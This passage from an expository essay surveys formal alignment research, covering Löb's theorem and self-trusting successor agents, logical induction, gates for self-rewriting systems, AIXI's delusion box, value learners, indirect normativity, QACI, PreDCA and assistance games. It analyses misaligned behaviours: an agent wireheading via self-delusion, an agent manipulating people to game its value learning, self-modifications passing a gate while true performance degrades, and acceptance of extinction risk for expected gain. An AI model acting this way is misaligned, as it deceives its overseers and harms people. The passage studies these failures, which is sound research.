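If *φ* is "0 = 1", then □*φ* → *φ* means that *T* is consistent, so Löb's theorem implies Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

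Line 2 of the signalling computer's argument requires □(*b* → *G*) → (*b* → *G*) for every action *b*. If *T* proved all of these, then by Löb's theorem *T* would also prove *b* → *G* for every *b*, and the computer could approve any action, including sending an express into an occupied section. With a sound *T*, the computer has to reject a faster copy of itself. It can't even affirm in *T* that its own present reasoning is sound, as *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out.

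### A hundred generations

Löb's theorem allows a theory to prove that a different, weaker theory is reliable. Given a sound theory *T*₀, we can form *T*₁ by adding, for every sentence *φ*, the axiom "if *T*₀ proves *φ*, then *φ*". We can then form *T*₂ from *T*₁ in the same way, and so on. Each new theory proves that the previous one is reliable.

An agent that reasons in *T*₁₀₀ can therefore approve a successor that reasons in *T*₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in *T*₉₈. After 100 approvals, the latest agent reasons in *T*₀ and cannot approve a successor. Each agent also has weaker axioms than its parent, which is a drawback if the aim is to build better machines. Combining all the numbered theories into one, *T*_ω, does not remove the limit. An agent using *T*_ω can approve a successor that uses *T*ₙ for any number *n*, but it has to pick a specific *n*, and only *n* more approvals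 can follow.

An AI doesn't need infinitely many rewrites, and a designer could start the countdown at a billion. One of the experts who reviewed MIRI's work in 2016 suggested more or less this. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that finite chains help "in a sense" but miss the underlying problem. The reviewer's suggestion is reasonable as engineering, but Soares is right that it falls short, because MIRI wanted to know how a reasoner can sensibly rely on its own reasoning, and a countdown doesn't explain that.

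### Repairs to the logic

Benja Fallenstein, also of MIRI, found a way to give every generation the same theory. The theory contains an extra symbol, *κ*, for an unspecified whole number. For every sentence *φ*(*κ*), it has the axiom that if *κ* > 0 and this theory proves *φ*(*κ*), then *φ*(*κ* − 1) is true. Löb's theorem does not apply, because each step from "proved" to "true" lowers *κ* by one.

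The theory is sound for every value of *κ*, by induction. If *κ* is 0, the new axioms are vacuously true. If the theory is sound when *κ* is *n*, then whatever it proves about *κ* is true of *n*, which is what it means for the new axioms to be true when *κ* is *n* + 1.

The designer then has to write *κ* into the goal, such as "no collision during the next *κ* steps". Suppose the successor takes over one step from now and acts only when it can prove that this goal will be met. Its parent can conclude that no collision will occur for *κ* − 1 steps after the handover, which makes *κ* steps counting from now. The successor can reason about its own successor in the same way, using the same theory, so no countdown occurs.

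Replacing *κ* with unlimited self-trust would be dangerous even if logic allowed it. In Yudkowsky's "procrastination paradox", an agent must ensure that somebody eventually presses a button. It reasons that its successor will ensure this, so it need not press the button today. Each successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses it. An agent with the goal "pressed within *κ* steps" can't put off the press, because its proof must also cover the case where *κ* is 0, in which it may assume nothing about its successor.

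The idea later became known as model polymorphism. *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, explores it in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic. Given a statement *φ*, their tool produces a machine-checked proof of "if HOL proves *φ*, then *φ*", assuming that a certain very large infinite set exists. HOL cannot prove that assumption, so the result does not conflict with Löb's theorem. They also implement model polymorphism, assuming an infinite hierarchy of such sets. One of the 2016 reviewers noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on an actual self-updating program, and had apparently not built an executable checker for proofs inside HOL, which such a program would need. Soares agreed, and said the follow-up project was going slowly because HOL itself was unpolished in places.

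Other repairs limit what the agent can express or do. *Paradoxes of rational agency* replaces "true" with a weaker notion, "assertible", and suggests restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes logics of belief and knowledge in which Löb's theorem can't be derived. Its basic logic of belief lacks any rule like □*φ* → □□*φ*, which line 2 of Löb's argument needs. This logic may describe humans well, since we do not always know what we know. It is less useful for a machine that searches for proofs in arithmetic, because there □*φ* → □□*φ* is a fact about provability that the designer can't remove.

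The obstacle also remains when proofs are limited in length. Andrew Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem in 2016. It concerns a family of statements *p*(*k*), one for each whole number *k*, and a length limit *f*(*k*) that grows fast enough. If the theory proves, for all large *k*, that *p*(*k*) is true whenever it has a proof no longer than *f*(*k*), then the theory proves *p*(*k*) for all large *k*. A real computer with limited memory therefore faces much the same difficulty as an ideal one. Critch also used the theorem to show how programs that read each other's source code can cooperate.

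### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that is 99.9% confident in its own reasoning, rather than certain, might escape Löb's theorem altogether. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz explored this in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They assign a probability *P*(*φ*) to every sentence, including sentences about *P* itself. Their reflection principle requires that for every *φ* and all fractions *a* and *b*:

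if *a* < *P*(*φ*) < *b*, then *P*("*a* < *P*(*φ*) < *b*") = 1

*P* is certain of its own values to any desired precision, but never of the exact figure. This imprecision prevents a paradox. Take a sentence *L* equivalent to "*P*(*L*) is less than ½". If *P*(*L*) were above ½, *P* would be certain of that and would have to give *L* probability 0. If it were below ½, *P* would have to give *L* probability 1. Both cases are contradictory, so *P*(*L*) is exactly ½, and *P* is certain only that the value is arbitrarily close to ½.

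The theorem states that for any consistent theory *T* there is a coherent *P* that gives *T*'s axioms probability 1 and satisfies the principle. The proof starts with the set of all coherent assignments that are certain of *T*. For each assignment *P* in this set, let *F*(*P*) be the set of assignments that are correct about *P*, in the sense of the principle. *F*(*P*) is never empty, because one can interpret the symbol "*P*" as the given assignment. It is also convex and closed, and it varies with *P* in a suitably continuous way. A version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some *P* belongs to its own *F*(*P*), which means that *P* is correct about itself and so satisfies the principle.

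The proof does not show how to compute such a *P*, and Demski and colleagues consider the system computationally infeasible. Fallenstein also found that agents relying on it can fall into the procrastination paradox.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor, gives an algorithm, though one far too slow to use. Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who has already worked out every consequence of its beliefs. A logical inductor instead sets prices each day for bets on mathematical sentences, such as "the millionth digit of π is 5", and revises them as it computes more. Its prices must not allow any trader with an efficient strategy to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and his colleagues prove that a computable procedure can meet this requirement, and derive many other properties from it.

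One of these properties is a form of self-trust. If the inductor assumes today that it will give a sentence a probability above 70% on some later day, then under that assumption it already gives the sentence a probability of at least about 70%. The theorem guarantees only that any shortfall shrinks to zero as the days go by, and it gives no date by which the shortfall is small. Demski and colleagues point out that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. A machine with this guarantee could therefore still badly distrust its future self on the day it decides whether to rewrite itself.

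*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) studies programs that estimate quantities from arguments weaker than proofs and revise the estimates when better arguments turn up. Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to these programs, and they could plausibly trust themselves, but no one has yet proved that they can.

### The reception from 2013 to 2016

Yudkowsky announced the tiling paper in a post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which describes it as an unreviewed draft whose content is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". He compared the work to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power. Such a description is a long way from building Deep Blue, he argued, but anyone who can't give one is confused about chess. The paper treats proof as only a starting point and leaves open how agents that maximise expected utility, or agents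 with limited computing power, should approve their successors.

A commenter objected that one could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that tunes its own evaluation. The commenter argued that with perhaps ten billion equally plausible models, work on any one of them would almost certainly prove irrelevant. Yudkowsky answered that a formal first attempt lets people state precisely what it cannot do. He said he would also be interested in a proof that one economy could build another while holding its basic prices constant. His reply explains how the paper could be useful to people already working on the problem, but doesn't show that they had chosen the right problem.

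*Tumblr on MIRI* records a 2014 exchange with a physicist in machine learning who wrote under the name su3su2u1. The physicist found the papers on Löb's theorem "actually interesting" and thought the result looked right, but complained that none of them had been peer-reviewed or listed as submitted to a journal. By the physicist's count, MIRI had produced six peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations in its entire existence. MIRI's defenders replied that it had turned to mathematics only in 2013.

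The complaint was fair at the time, but several of the results have since been peer-reviewed. Fallenstein and Soares presented model polymorphism at a conference on artificial general intelligence in 2014. The HOL paper appeared at the 2015 conference on Interactive Theorem Proving, and a 2026 survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, still cites it. A short version of *Logical Induction* appeared at a conference in 2017, and Critch's theorem was published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

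The closest outside scrutiny came from the Open Philanthropy Project, which was considering a grant to MIRI in 2016. It asked twelve anonymous reviewers (four of its own advisers and eight outside experts) to assess three papers. One was the HOL paper. The other two, *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, were forerunners of logical induction. The first gives a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that respects logical relations between them, and the second gives one that learns from patterns, such as the frequency of 5s among the digits of π. Soares thought neither was particularly compelling alone. He was interested because the simple methods for the two tasks conflicted, and attempts to combine them had led to *Logical Induction*.

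The reviewers were not very impressed. One found gaps that looked reparable in a central proof of *Asymptotic Convergence*, and Jessica Taylor of MIRI published clarifications. Another reviewer, discussing *Inductive Coherence*, pointed out that a guarantee about what a system will eventually believe does not stop it from being certain of something false in the meantime, and that a system that misses some patterns could be perfectly safe if it is appropriately uncertain. The same criticism applies to the self-trust theorem.

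The main doubt was whether this work matters for real machines. Two of the Open Philanthropy Project's advisers thought that Löb's theorem would probably not be a problem for practical AI. One expected such AI to reason by heuristics and use logic where it is useful. The other argued that the problem probably disappears for a reasoner that works with probabilities and judges its own reliability on the kind of evidence humans use. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had made the related criticism that an agent's proofs about its environment rest on assumed probabilities, so they are no more reliable than statistical estimates.

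Soares conceded that practical advanced AI will "almost certainly not be logic-based", that probabilistic reasoners probably avoid the problem, and that humans more or less manage to trust themselves. He studied logic because it has well-developed tools for describing reasoning about programs. His strongest reply was that heuristics which approximate an unworkable method will probably not work well either, and that the self-reference behind Löb's theorem is not peculiar to logic. But this is a reason to look for workable probabilistic methods, and the reviewers could accept it while still doubting the value of a reflection principle for HOL. Soares attributed the remaining disagreement to his greater pessimism about making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and to his greater hope that basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

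### Tiling by expected utility

Demski and colleagues moved the question to agents that maximise expected utility. They treat a policy as a table in which each row gives the action for one observation. A self-modifying action fixes the action in some other row. Their agents follow Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which picks the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything. Demski and colleagues prove three theorems and criticise all three.

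The simplest result concerns UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory in which the agent chooses its whole table of responses to observations at once. The result assumes that the world is fair, meaning that utility depends on what the agent does and not on how it came to do it. For any self-modifying policy there is then an ordinary policy with the same outward behaviour and the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The paper describes this result as unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in advance has no later self to trust.

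The older version, UDT 1.0, chooses one row at a time and can fail to coordinate its choices. Suppose somebody asks it twice to press a red or a green button, wiping its memory in between but telling it which attempt this is. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red on the other attempt, it presses red on this one too and gets $5, when choosing green in both rows would have earned $10. The second theorem assumes that such failures don't happen, an assumption the authors call "bold and unjustifiable".

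Their third theorem has the agent reason about its own decision procedure. The agent knows that its choice in the other row will maximise expected utility, but not what the choice will be. The proof has four steps:

1. The expected utility of the self-modifying action equals that of a sham version, which looks the same from outside but changes nothing, given that the other row already holds the forced entry.
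2. This is no higher than the expected utility of the best pair of choices, one for each row.
3. That in turn is no higher than what the agent expects if its own procedure fills the other row.
4. The agent knows that its procedure *will* fill the other row, so this equals the expected utility of its best ordinary action.

The agent therefore has nothing to gain from self-modification. But each modification can change only one row and cannot trigger another modification, so the agent cannot replace its whole program. Line 3 also requires the agent to know how good its best choice will be before it knows what that choice is. And the agent may still be indifferent between rewriting itself and not, in which case the theorem does not rule out a rewrite. Demski and colleagues present the results as preliminary sketches.

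A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption behind line 3. If the agent's estimate of its best choice is off by at most *ε*, self-modification can look better to it by at most *ε*. For a suitable learning agent, and under further assumptions about how its choices in different situations are related, the average error over time falls to zero. However, large errors could still occur at ever longer intervals, and a single rewrite may be irreversible. On the logical side, *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) describes a toy program that accepts provably safe successors, fails to prove itself safe, and regains its self-trust after a small change to its rule.

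### Gates for systems that rewrite themselves now

AI systems now revise their own prompts and propose changes to their own components, and an automated gate, such as a test suite, decides which changes to accept. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no gate can accept every improvement and reject every other change if it must always reach a decision and the programs are unrestricted.

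The proof needs only a simple score. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current program scores 0, and the proposed replacement runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate then either accepts a program that is no better or rejects an improvement. Letting the gate flip coins and err up to a third of the time does not help. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result on what programs can decide about other programs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses a similar argument to prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safe program will still be safe after its next rewrite.

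Neither result rules out the Gödel machine, which avoids bad rewrites by rejecting many good ones. A gate that rejects everything is safe in this sense. Moser and colleagues also show that both guarantees can be recovered if the gate scores each program only on what it does within a fixed number of steps and considers only a fixed number of proposals. The gate can then run every proposal and pick one that raises this bounded score, if one exists. They checked this theorem and the two main impossibility theorems in Lean.

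The guarantee covers only the bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises that score and lowers the true score, so a system can pass its gate at every update while getting steadily worse at what its designers wanted.

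## Formulas for the goal itself

A machine that provably keeps its goal through every rewrite still needs a good goal. Yudkowsky's third problem was to translate a human intention into mathematics, and from 2011 onwards several researchers tried to solve it by writing the goal as a formula. Their formulas describe how to find out what is good instead of listing it. The answer comes either from evidence that the machine collects or from what certain people would decide after a very long period of thought.

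### AIXI and the delusion box

The early formulas modify AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation, which includes a reward. It does not know what environment it is in, so it considers every computer program that would have produced its observations so far. A program of *n* bits gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting is known as the universal prior. If *h* is the history so far, AIXI takes the action *a* with the highest value *v*(*ha*), where

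*v*(*ha*) = Σₒ *P*(*o* | *ha*) *v*(*hao*)

*v*(*h*) = *u*(*h*) + *γ* maxₐ *v*(*ha*)

*P*(*o* | *ha*) is the probability of the next observation *o* under the prior, *u*(*h*) is the latest reward, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. According to Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hutter proved that AIXI maximises expected value but that no program can compute its choices.

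AIXI also sits outside its environment and exchanges only actions and observations with it, whereas a real machine is a physical part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the obstacles to formalising good reasoning for such a machine, which must use models small enough to fit inside the world they describe.

Because AIXI maximises reward, it has the green-button problem. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau restated that problem using a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent replace its observations with any it likes, including a permanent reward of 1. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 on average and the agent is 90% sure that the box exists. Looking for the box and using it is worth at least 0.9. Honest work is worth at most 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82, even if it earns a perfect reward when there is no box. Ring and Orseau concluded that reward-seeking agents will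 choose the box. Hibbard accepts the conclusion but points out that their arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs.

### Learning which utility function is right

That same year the AI researcher Daniel Dewey proposed replacing the reward with uncertainty about the goal. Dewey's "value learner" has a pool of possible utility functions and chooses the action *a* that maximises

Σₕ *P*₁(*h* | *a*) Σ_*U* *P*₂(*U* | *h*) *U*(*h*)

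In this formula, *h* ranges over complete histories, from the agent's first step to its last. *P*₁ is the probability of a history given the action, and *P*₂ is the probability that *U* is the right utility function given that history.

For example, a hotel robot does not know whether a guest wants tea or coffee. One utility function gives 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, the other does the reverse, and the robot considers the first 60% likely to be right. Serving tea at once has an expected utility of 0.6, and serving coffee has 0.4. Asking first reduces utility by 0.1 because of the delay, but the robot then knows which function is right and can get 0.9 either way, so it asks.

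The formula gives this answer only because it evaluates each future using the probabilities the robot will have *in that future*. With today's 60:40 weights, the robot could expect at most 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 after asking, so it wouldn't ask. *Value learners & wireheading* makes the same point with a drone that delivers sandwiches. The post also explains why the rule is less dangerous than it looks. *P*₂ is part of the agent's mathematical definition, not a hardware setting that the agent could tamper with to raise its score.

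It may still be able to tamper with the evidence. Suppose the hotel has only instant coffee, which scores at most 0.5. Asking honestly is now worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. If *P*₂ treats the guest's answer as true, a robot that talks every guest into saying "tea" has an expected score of 0.9. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, works out when agents have a reason to manipulate their own learning like this, and gives an example of an agent that has no such reason because it is indifferent to the outcome. A *P*₂ that treats a coaxed "tea" as no evidence would also help in the hotel, because the weights would stay at 60:40 and the manipulation would be worth only 0.54.

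All of this depends on *P*₂, and Dewey leaves it to the designers to say what counts as evidence about the right utility function. The formula therefore specifies exactly where human values enter the calculation, but not what they are.

### What Hibbard proved

Hibbard, who had criticised the institute's vagueness in 2003, went on to write formulas too. *Model-based Utility Functions* tackles the delusion box. The agent first finds the program *q* that best explains its history, and then scores the states of the world according to *q* instead of scoring its observations:

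*u*(*h*) = Σ_*z* *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) *u*_*q*(*h*, *z*)

Each *z* is a possible sequence of hidden states in the model. An agent that blinds itself becomes less sure of *z* and so makes worse choices. In one toy world, the agent scores 1 whenever its last action matches a variable that it can observe and can predict on three steps out of four. It averages 0.875 if it keeps observing the variable and 0.5 if it uses the delusion box.

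Hibbard proves as a proposition that a similar toy agent avoids the box, but acknowledges that two examples do not establish the result for a broad class of agents. The argument also needs some randomness in the world, because in a fully predictable world an agent with an accurate model loses nothing by giving up its observations. Everitt and Hutter, in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), construct a utility function over states that strongly favours self-delusion, because it scores a state by the reward signal *after* the agent has altered it. Hibbard replied privately that model-based functions are different in spirit. He may be right, but the counterexample shows that defining utility over states is not enough to prevent self-delusion.

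A further proposition is that an agent will not modify its utility function if it changes its policy only for a strict improvement, its discount rate is constant, and the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program. This agrees with the results on Gödel machines.

Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, from the same year, comes closest to a formula for Friendliness. It splits the AI into two agents. The first only watches people and reports a model of the world, including each person's values. The second acts, using a utility function computed from that model. Hibbard proves two results, both about the first agent.

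The first concerns computability. Hibbard replaces AIXI's mixture of all programs with the single most probable program of finite memory. A program of *n* bits scores 4⁻ⁿ, its prior weight, times the probability that it produces the observed history. A lookup table that replays the history produces it with certainty, so a table of *n* bits scores 4⁻ⁿ, and every longer program scores less. The best program therefore has at most *n* bits, and a computer can find it by trying the finitely many programs within that limit. This improves on AIXI in principle, but a table of only 1,000 bits would leave about 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs to try.

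The other result is about "unintended instrumental actions", such as seizing computers to calculate better. Hibbard proves that the first agent will report its model accurately and do nothing else. The history is complete before the calculation starts, so the report cannot change the data it has to fit. The agent also makes no predictions, so it cannot choose its report for the effect it will have. Hibbard admits that this may seem obvious. The theorem also makes the large assumption that the "safe, human-level surrogate AI agents" that talk to people for the first agent are in fact safe. The first agent needs these surrogates because a model of people's values requires conversations with people, and it must not act itself.

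The second agent has a formula but no such proof. The agent shows a simulated version of each person a possible future, asks for a score between 0 and 1, passes the score through a function *f* and averages the results over everyone. *f* rises more steeply for low scores. With *f*(*x*) = (3*x* − *x*²)/2, for example, raising one person's score from 0.1 to 0.2 counts about twice as much as raising another's from 0.8 to 0.9. The simulated people judge the future by their *present* values, so the agent cannot raise the average by making people easier to please. The average covers a fixed list of people alive at the start, so the agent cannot raise it by creating new people who are delighted with everything. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* later develops the use of present values into a general form of utility function that evaluates one moment using the values of people at another.

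Hibbard argues that the second agent will at least not cause human extinction, because every sane person gives extinction close to the lowest score. This doesn't follow, because the agent maximises an expected value and will accept some risk of extinction for a large enough gain. Suppose the average score is 0.6, extinction scores 0, and some action has a 14% chance of killing everyone but otherwise raises the average permanently to 0.7. The agent should take that action, since 0.86 × 0.7 is slightly more than 0.6. Few of the people whose scores went into the average would agree to that gamble.

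### A goal defined by somebody's deliberation

Simulated people who give quick scores may judge poorly. Extrapolated volition relied on much longer reflection, but the 2004 essay left the crucial step undefined. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) defined that step. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure that picks out the right values, instead of the values themselves.

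The definition has three parts:

1. Record a great deal of data about how one person responds to inputs. The simplest program that reproduces the data serves as the mathematical model of that person.
2. Place the model in an imaginary environment where it can think for as long as it needs, with very powerful computers to help.
3. Whatever number the process finally returns is the utility that the AI must maximise.

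The number can depend on what the AI does, because the imagined person could use the computers to simulate the real world and score the outcome.

Nobody has to run this process to define its result. In *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, erabinov compares the result to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but very hard to calculate. The AI would reason about the result as a mathematician reasons about such a number. Even an AI of modest ability could guess that a thoughtful person with centuries to spare would not ask for everyone's death. The risk is that guesses prove inadequate and the AI converts a large part of the universe into computers to work out the rest.

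Christiano believed the proposal was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it "an adequate solution to the AI control problem". No theorem accompanies the proposal, and its first step is uncomputable in general, because no program can always find the shortest program that reproduces given data.

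In 2019 June Ku published a more elaborate definition called MetaEthical.AI, which the accompanying post, *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, sums up as "AIXI for Friendliness". The program is given a complete causal model of the world and of the adult brains in it, so Ku does not need a mathematical method for locating people. It also assumes unlimited computing power.

The program looks for the decision algorithm that each brain implements. A candidate algorithm must mirror the brain's causal structure and compress its behaviour well. It must also be charitable, which in philosophy means attributing to the person beliefs and preferences that are as coherent and rational as the facts allow. The program then considers many ways the person's thinking could continue and gives more weight to those that better meet the person's own standards for deciding. The weighted result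 is the person's "rational values", and another function combines everyone's rational values.

Unlike most philosophy, MetaEthical.AI is written as code, in a language built on set theory called setlX, so it has to state every step. Ku knows of only one uncomputable part, the measure of how far something can be compressed, and would replace it with a finite approximation. The rest is computable, though its running time may be, in Ku's words, "super-duper exponentially exponential". When Ku described the procedures, about 42% of them, mostly the easier ones, had an automated test. Passing a test shows that a procedure does what Ku meant on a few small inputs. The project has no theorem showing that the output is good, or even stable.

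The explicit code allowed readers to find a mistake. In the discussion of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a commenter noticed that the final function only ranks outcomes. Suppose *A* ranks above *B* and *B* above *C*, and the AI must either choose *B* for certain or toss a coin between *A* and *C*. If the utilities of *A*, *B* and *C* are 1, 0.9 and 0, it should choose *B*. If they are 1, 0.1 and 0, it should toss the coin. The ranking is the same in both cases, so the formula can't determine the choice, and an AI in an uncertain world faces such choices constantly. Ku agreed and planned to have people's preferences range over gambles as well as outcomes. The same commenter observed that merging two outcomes that everybody regards as the same changes the compromise between people. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, cites theorems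 that present deeper obstacles to combining values.

### Finding a person in a universe of programs

The brains are already labeled in Ku's inputs, but an AI that starts with only a universal prior has no such labels. Its hypotheses are programs that generate whole worlds, and the person whose wishes are supposed to count is somewhere in the output of one of them. Two later proposals are attempts to locate that person.

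Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, proposed PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance) in 2022. An agent is a *precursor* of the AI if the AI would not exist had that agent behaved differently. This definition includes the people who built the AI but excludes a distant alien who happens to resemble them. The AI detects its precursors, picks out the ones it ought to serve, infers their utility functions and acts on them.

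The inference uses a formula. The weight of a utility function *U* for an agent *G* is proportional to

2^(−*K*(*U*)) / (probability that a random policy does at least as well as *G*, judged by *U*)

*K*(*U*) is the length in bits of the shortest program for *U*. For a strong chess player, the goal "win at chess" might need 10 bits on some suitable scale, and if one random policy in a million does as well as the player, its weight is about 977. "Move some pieces" might need only 5 bits, but if half of all random policies do as well, its weight is 0.06. The formula therefore favours simple goals that the agent pursues with unusual skill. One weakness is that it gives little weight to goals that people care about deeply but pursue badly, which may include many moral goals.

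PreDCA rests on Kosoy's "infra-Bayesian physicalism", a theory of worlds in which a hypothesis specifies which computations the universe runs. The theory has its own theorems, but none of them shows that the inferred function is what the precursors want. The classification step is the least specified. Evolution also contributed to the AI's existence, so the definition needs a test that admits programmers and excludes natural selection. *K*(*U*) is uncomputable, as in Ku's case. By 2023 Kosoy had reworked the proposal under the name "physicalist superimitation", as part of a much larger research agenda.

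Tamsin Leake, of the small research group Orthogonal, proposes a formula called QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), which locates the person using a file. Someone puts a long, unique piece of data, the question, on a computer, and the person using the computer later saves another piece of data, the answer. The formula searches the possible worlds for the place where the question occurs, replaces it with a different question, lets the world run on from there, and reads off the answer the person would have given.

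The person can use that answer to ask another question of a further copy of the same interval, so a few days of real time can produce a very long chain of thought. The chain ends with a piece of mathematics that scores the AI's options. This is close to Christiano's deliberation, but the thinking happens in a counterfactual version of the actual world, so no one has to design a virtual environment.

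The hard part is finding the file. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* introduces a "carver", a function that splits a world into the piece of data and everything else, so that one can replace the data without changing the rest. A carver returns "garbage" in the immense majority of cases when applied to another world. The hope is that the cases where it works will outweigh the noise. This is a mathematical claim that one could in principle make exact and prove or refute, but so far it remains a hope. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, say that their version has "most critical details filled in". It builds the goal from basic set theory and sums over so many possible worlds that nobody could compute it.

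### Exact, and possibly wrong

Any of these formulas could be precise and still specify the wrong goal. A powerful machine acts as its makers programmed it, and Soares warns in *The Value Learning Problem* that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". erabinov shows that some decisions in Christiano's definition look technical but are moral. One is whether the simulated person should feel hunger, which makes people less clear-headed and less generous but is also part of how they come to care about the suffering of others. Somebody also has to choose whose brain to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how many years of thought, and any of these choices might change the answer. erabinov doubts that anyone has useful intuitions about how long the simulation should run.

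A defender can answer that every proposal involves the same choices and that formulas make them visible. The flaw in Ku's ranking supports this, since the prose of 2004 had no ranking function in which anyone could have caught it. But the commenter found that flaw by reading a definition whose parts were all visible. In Christiano's formula and in QACI, most of the content is inside the person's head and develops over a long imagined period of deliberation, where no reviewer can check it.

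A commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart* preferred Christiano's version because it assumes less about what morality is. The commenter also doubted that people's basic standards determine their moral views, because those views seem to depend heavily on the status games people are playing. Someone whose status depends on never changing their mind might not want to reflect, and a procedure that follows their own standards would follow that preference too.

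A more technical objection is that the search for a human may find something else. The universal prior favours short programs, and the shortest program that reproduces a person's recorded behaviour may be an impostor that doesn't contain the person. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so an impostor that takes 100 fewer bits to describe outweighs the human by a factor of about 10³⁰. Christiano argued in 2016 that some impostors might be deliberate. A simple universe could contain intelligent beings who work out that others are consulting the universal prior. They could arrange for their universe to output the expected data, then change it when the output starts to matter.

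Using more data makes accidental matches less likely. A random 2,048-bit key will practically never occur twice by chance, so QACI's file is unlikely to match a random stretch of some other world. But a backup, or a simulation run by somebody else, contains the same key, so more data doesn't help against copies. Kosoy instead changes the prior. In AIXI, a hypothesis has to describe the universe and also specify where in it the agent's observations come from, and impostors succeed by making the second part short to describe. Infra-Bayesian physicalism removes that part. This is the most principled reply, but it has not yet produced a theorem that the procedure finds the right people.

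The formulas also assume that what a person wants is a utility function that already exists or will exist by the end of the deliberation. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) questions this assumption, arguing that simple utility functions have hidden the way human values generate one another. On this view, a machine should infer some of a person's values from the person's other values as well as from behaviour. Ku's program, with its standards for deciding what to value, is closer to this view than Dewey's pool of functions is.

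No proof connects any of the formulas to what is good for people. To some extent none could, because a proof would need a premise that says what is good, and these formulas were proposed because nobody can write one. In *formal alignment*, Leake defends the approach on the narrower grounds that, with an exact goal, there is at least an objective answer to whether maximising it with unlimited capability would turn out well. That is true and useful, but nobody can work out the answer, so it gives little reassurance to anyone deciding whether to switch the machine on.

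These formulas all fall short of defining Friendliness, though some come closer than others. Dewey and Hibbard define agents exactly but leave human values to be filled in, Dewey by an evidence rule and Hibbard by a learned model. Christiano's goal is a definite mathematical object once somebody supplies the recordings and the environment. Ku's is too, apart from the faulty ranking, once somebody supplies the brains. QACI's goal is nearly a definite mathematical object, while PreDCA is still a research programme with some exact parts. The finished formulas define a *candidate* for the goal of a Friendly AI, but the claim that pursuing it would be good for people remains informal.

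Part of that claim could become a precise conjecture. If the method is sound, its result shouldn't depend much on arbitrary choices. The ranking of outcomes should be similar whether the deliberation lasts one hundred years or two hundred, and whichever sensible person does it. Proving this would require a mathematical account of how people change their minds. The formulas don't need one because they specify a brain and define the result by simulating it.

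## Machines that learn what a person wants

Christiano, Ku and Leake each define a goal through a long imagined deliberation that nobody can inspect. In 2016 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed instead that the machine learn a living person's goal while the two work together.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) started from inverse reinforcement learning, a method of inferring, from someone's behaviour, the reward function they are maximising. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out two flaws in using this method alone. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn to want coffee for itself, rather than to want that person to have coffee. Second, the method assumes that the person acts as efficiently as possible, but someone who knows that a robot is learning would do better to slow down, explain the steps and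 show it where the spare coffee is.

### The assistance game

Their alternative, which later writers call an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot. The game is a tuple

*M* = ⟨*S*, {*A*ᴴ, *A*ᴿ}, *T*, {Θ, *R*}, *P*₀, *γ*⟩

- *S* is the set of states the world can be in.
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot.
- *T* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions.
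- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, *θ*, describes what this human wants.
- *R* gives the reward for a state and a pair of actions, given *θ*.
- *P*₀ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and *θ*.
- *γ*, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count.

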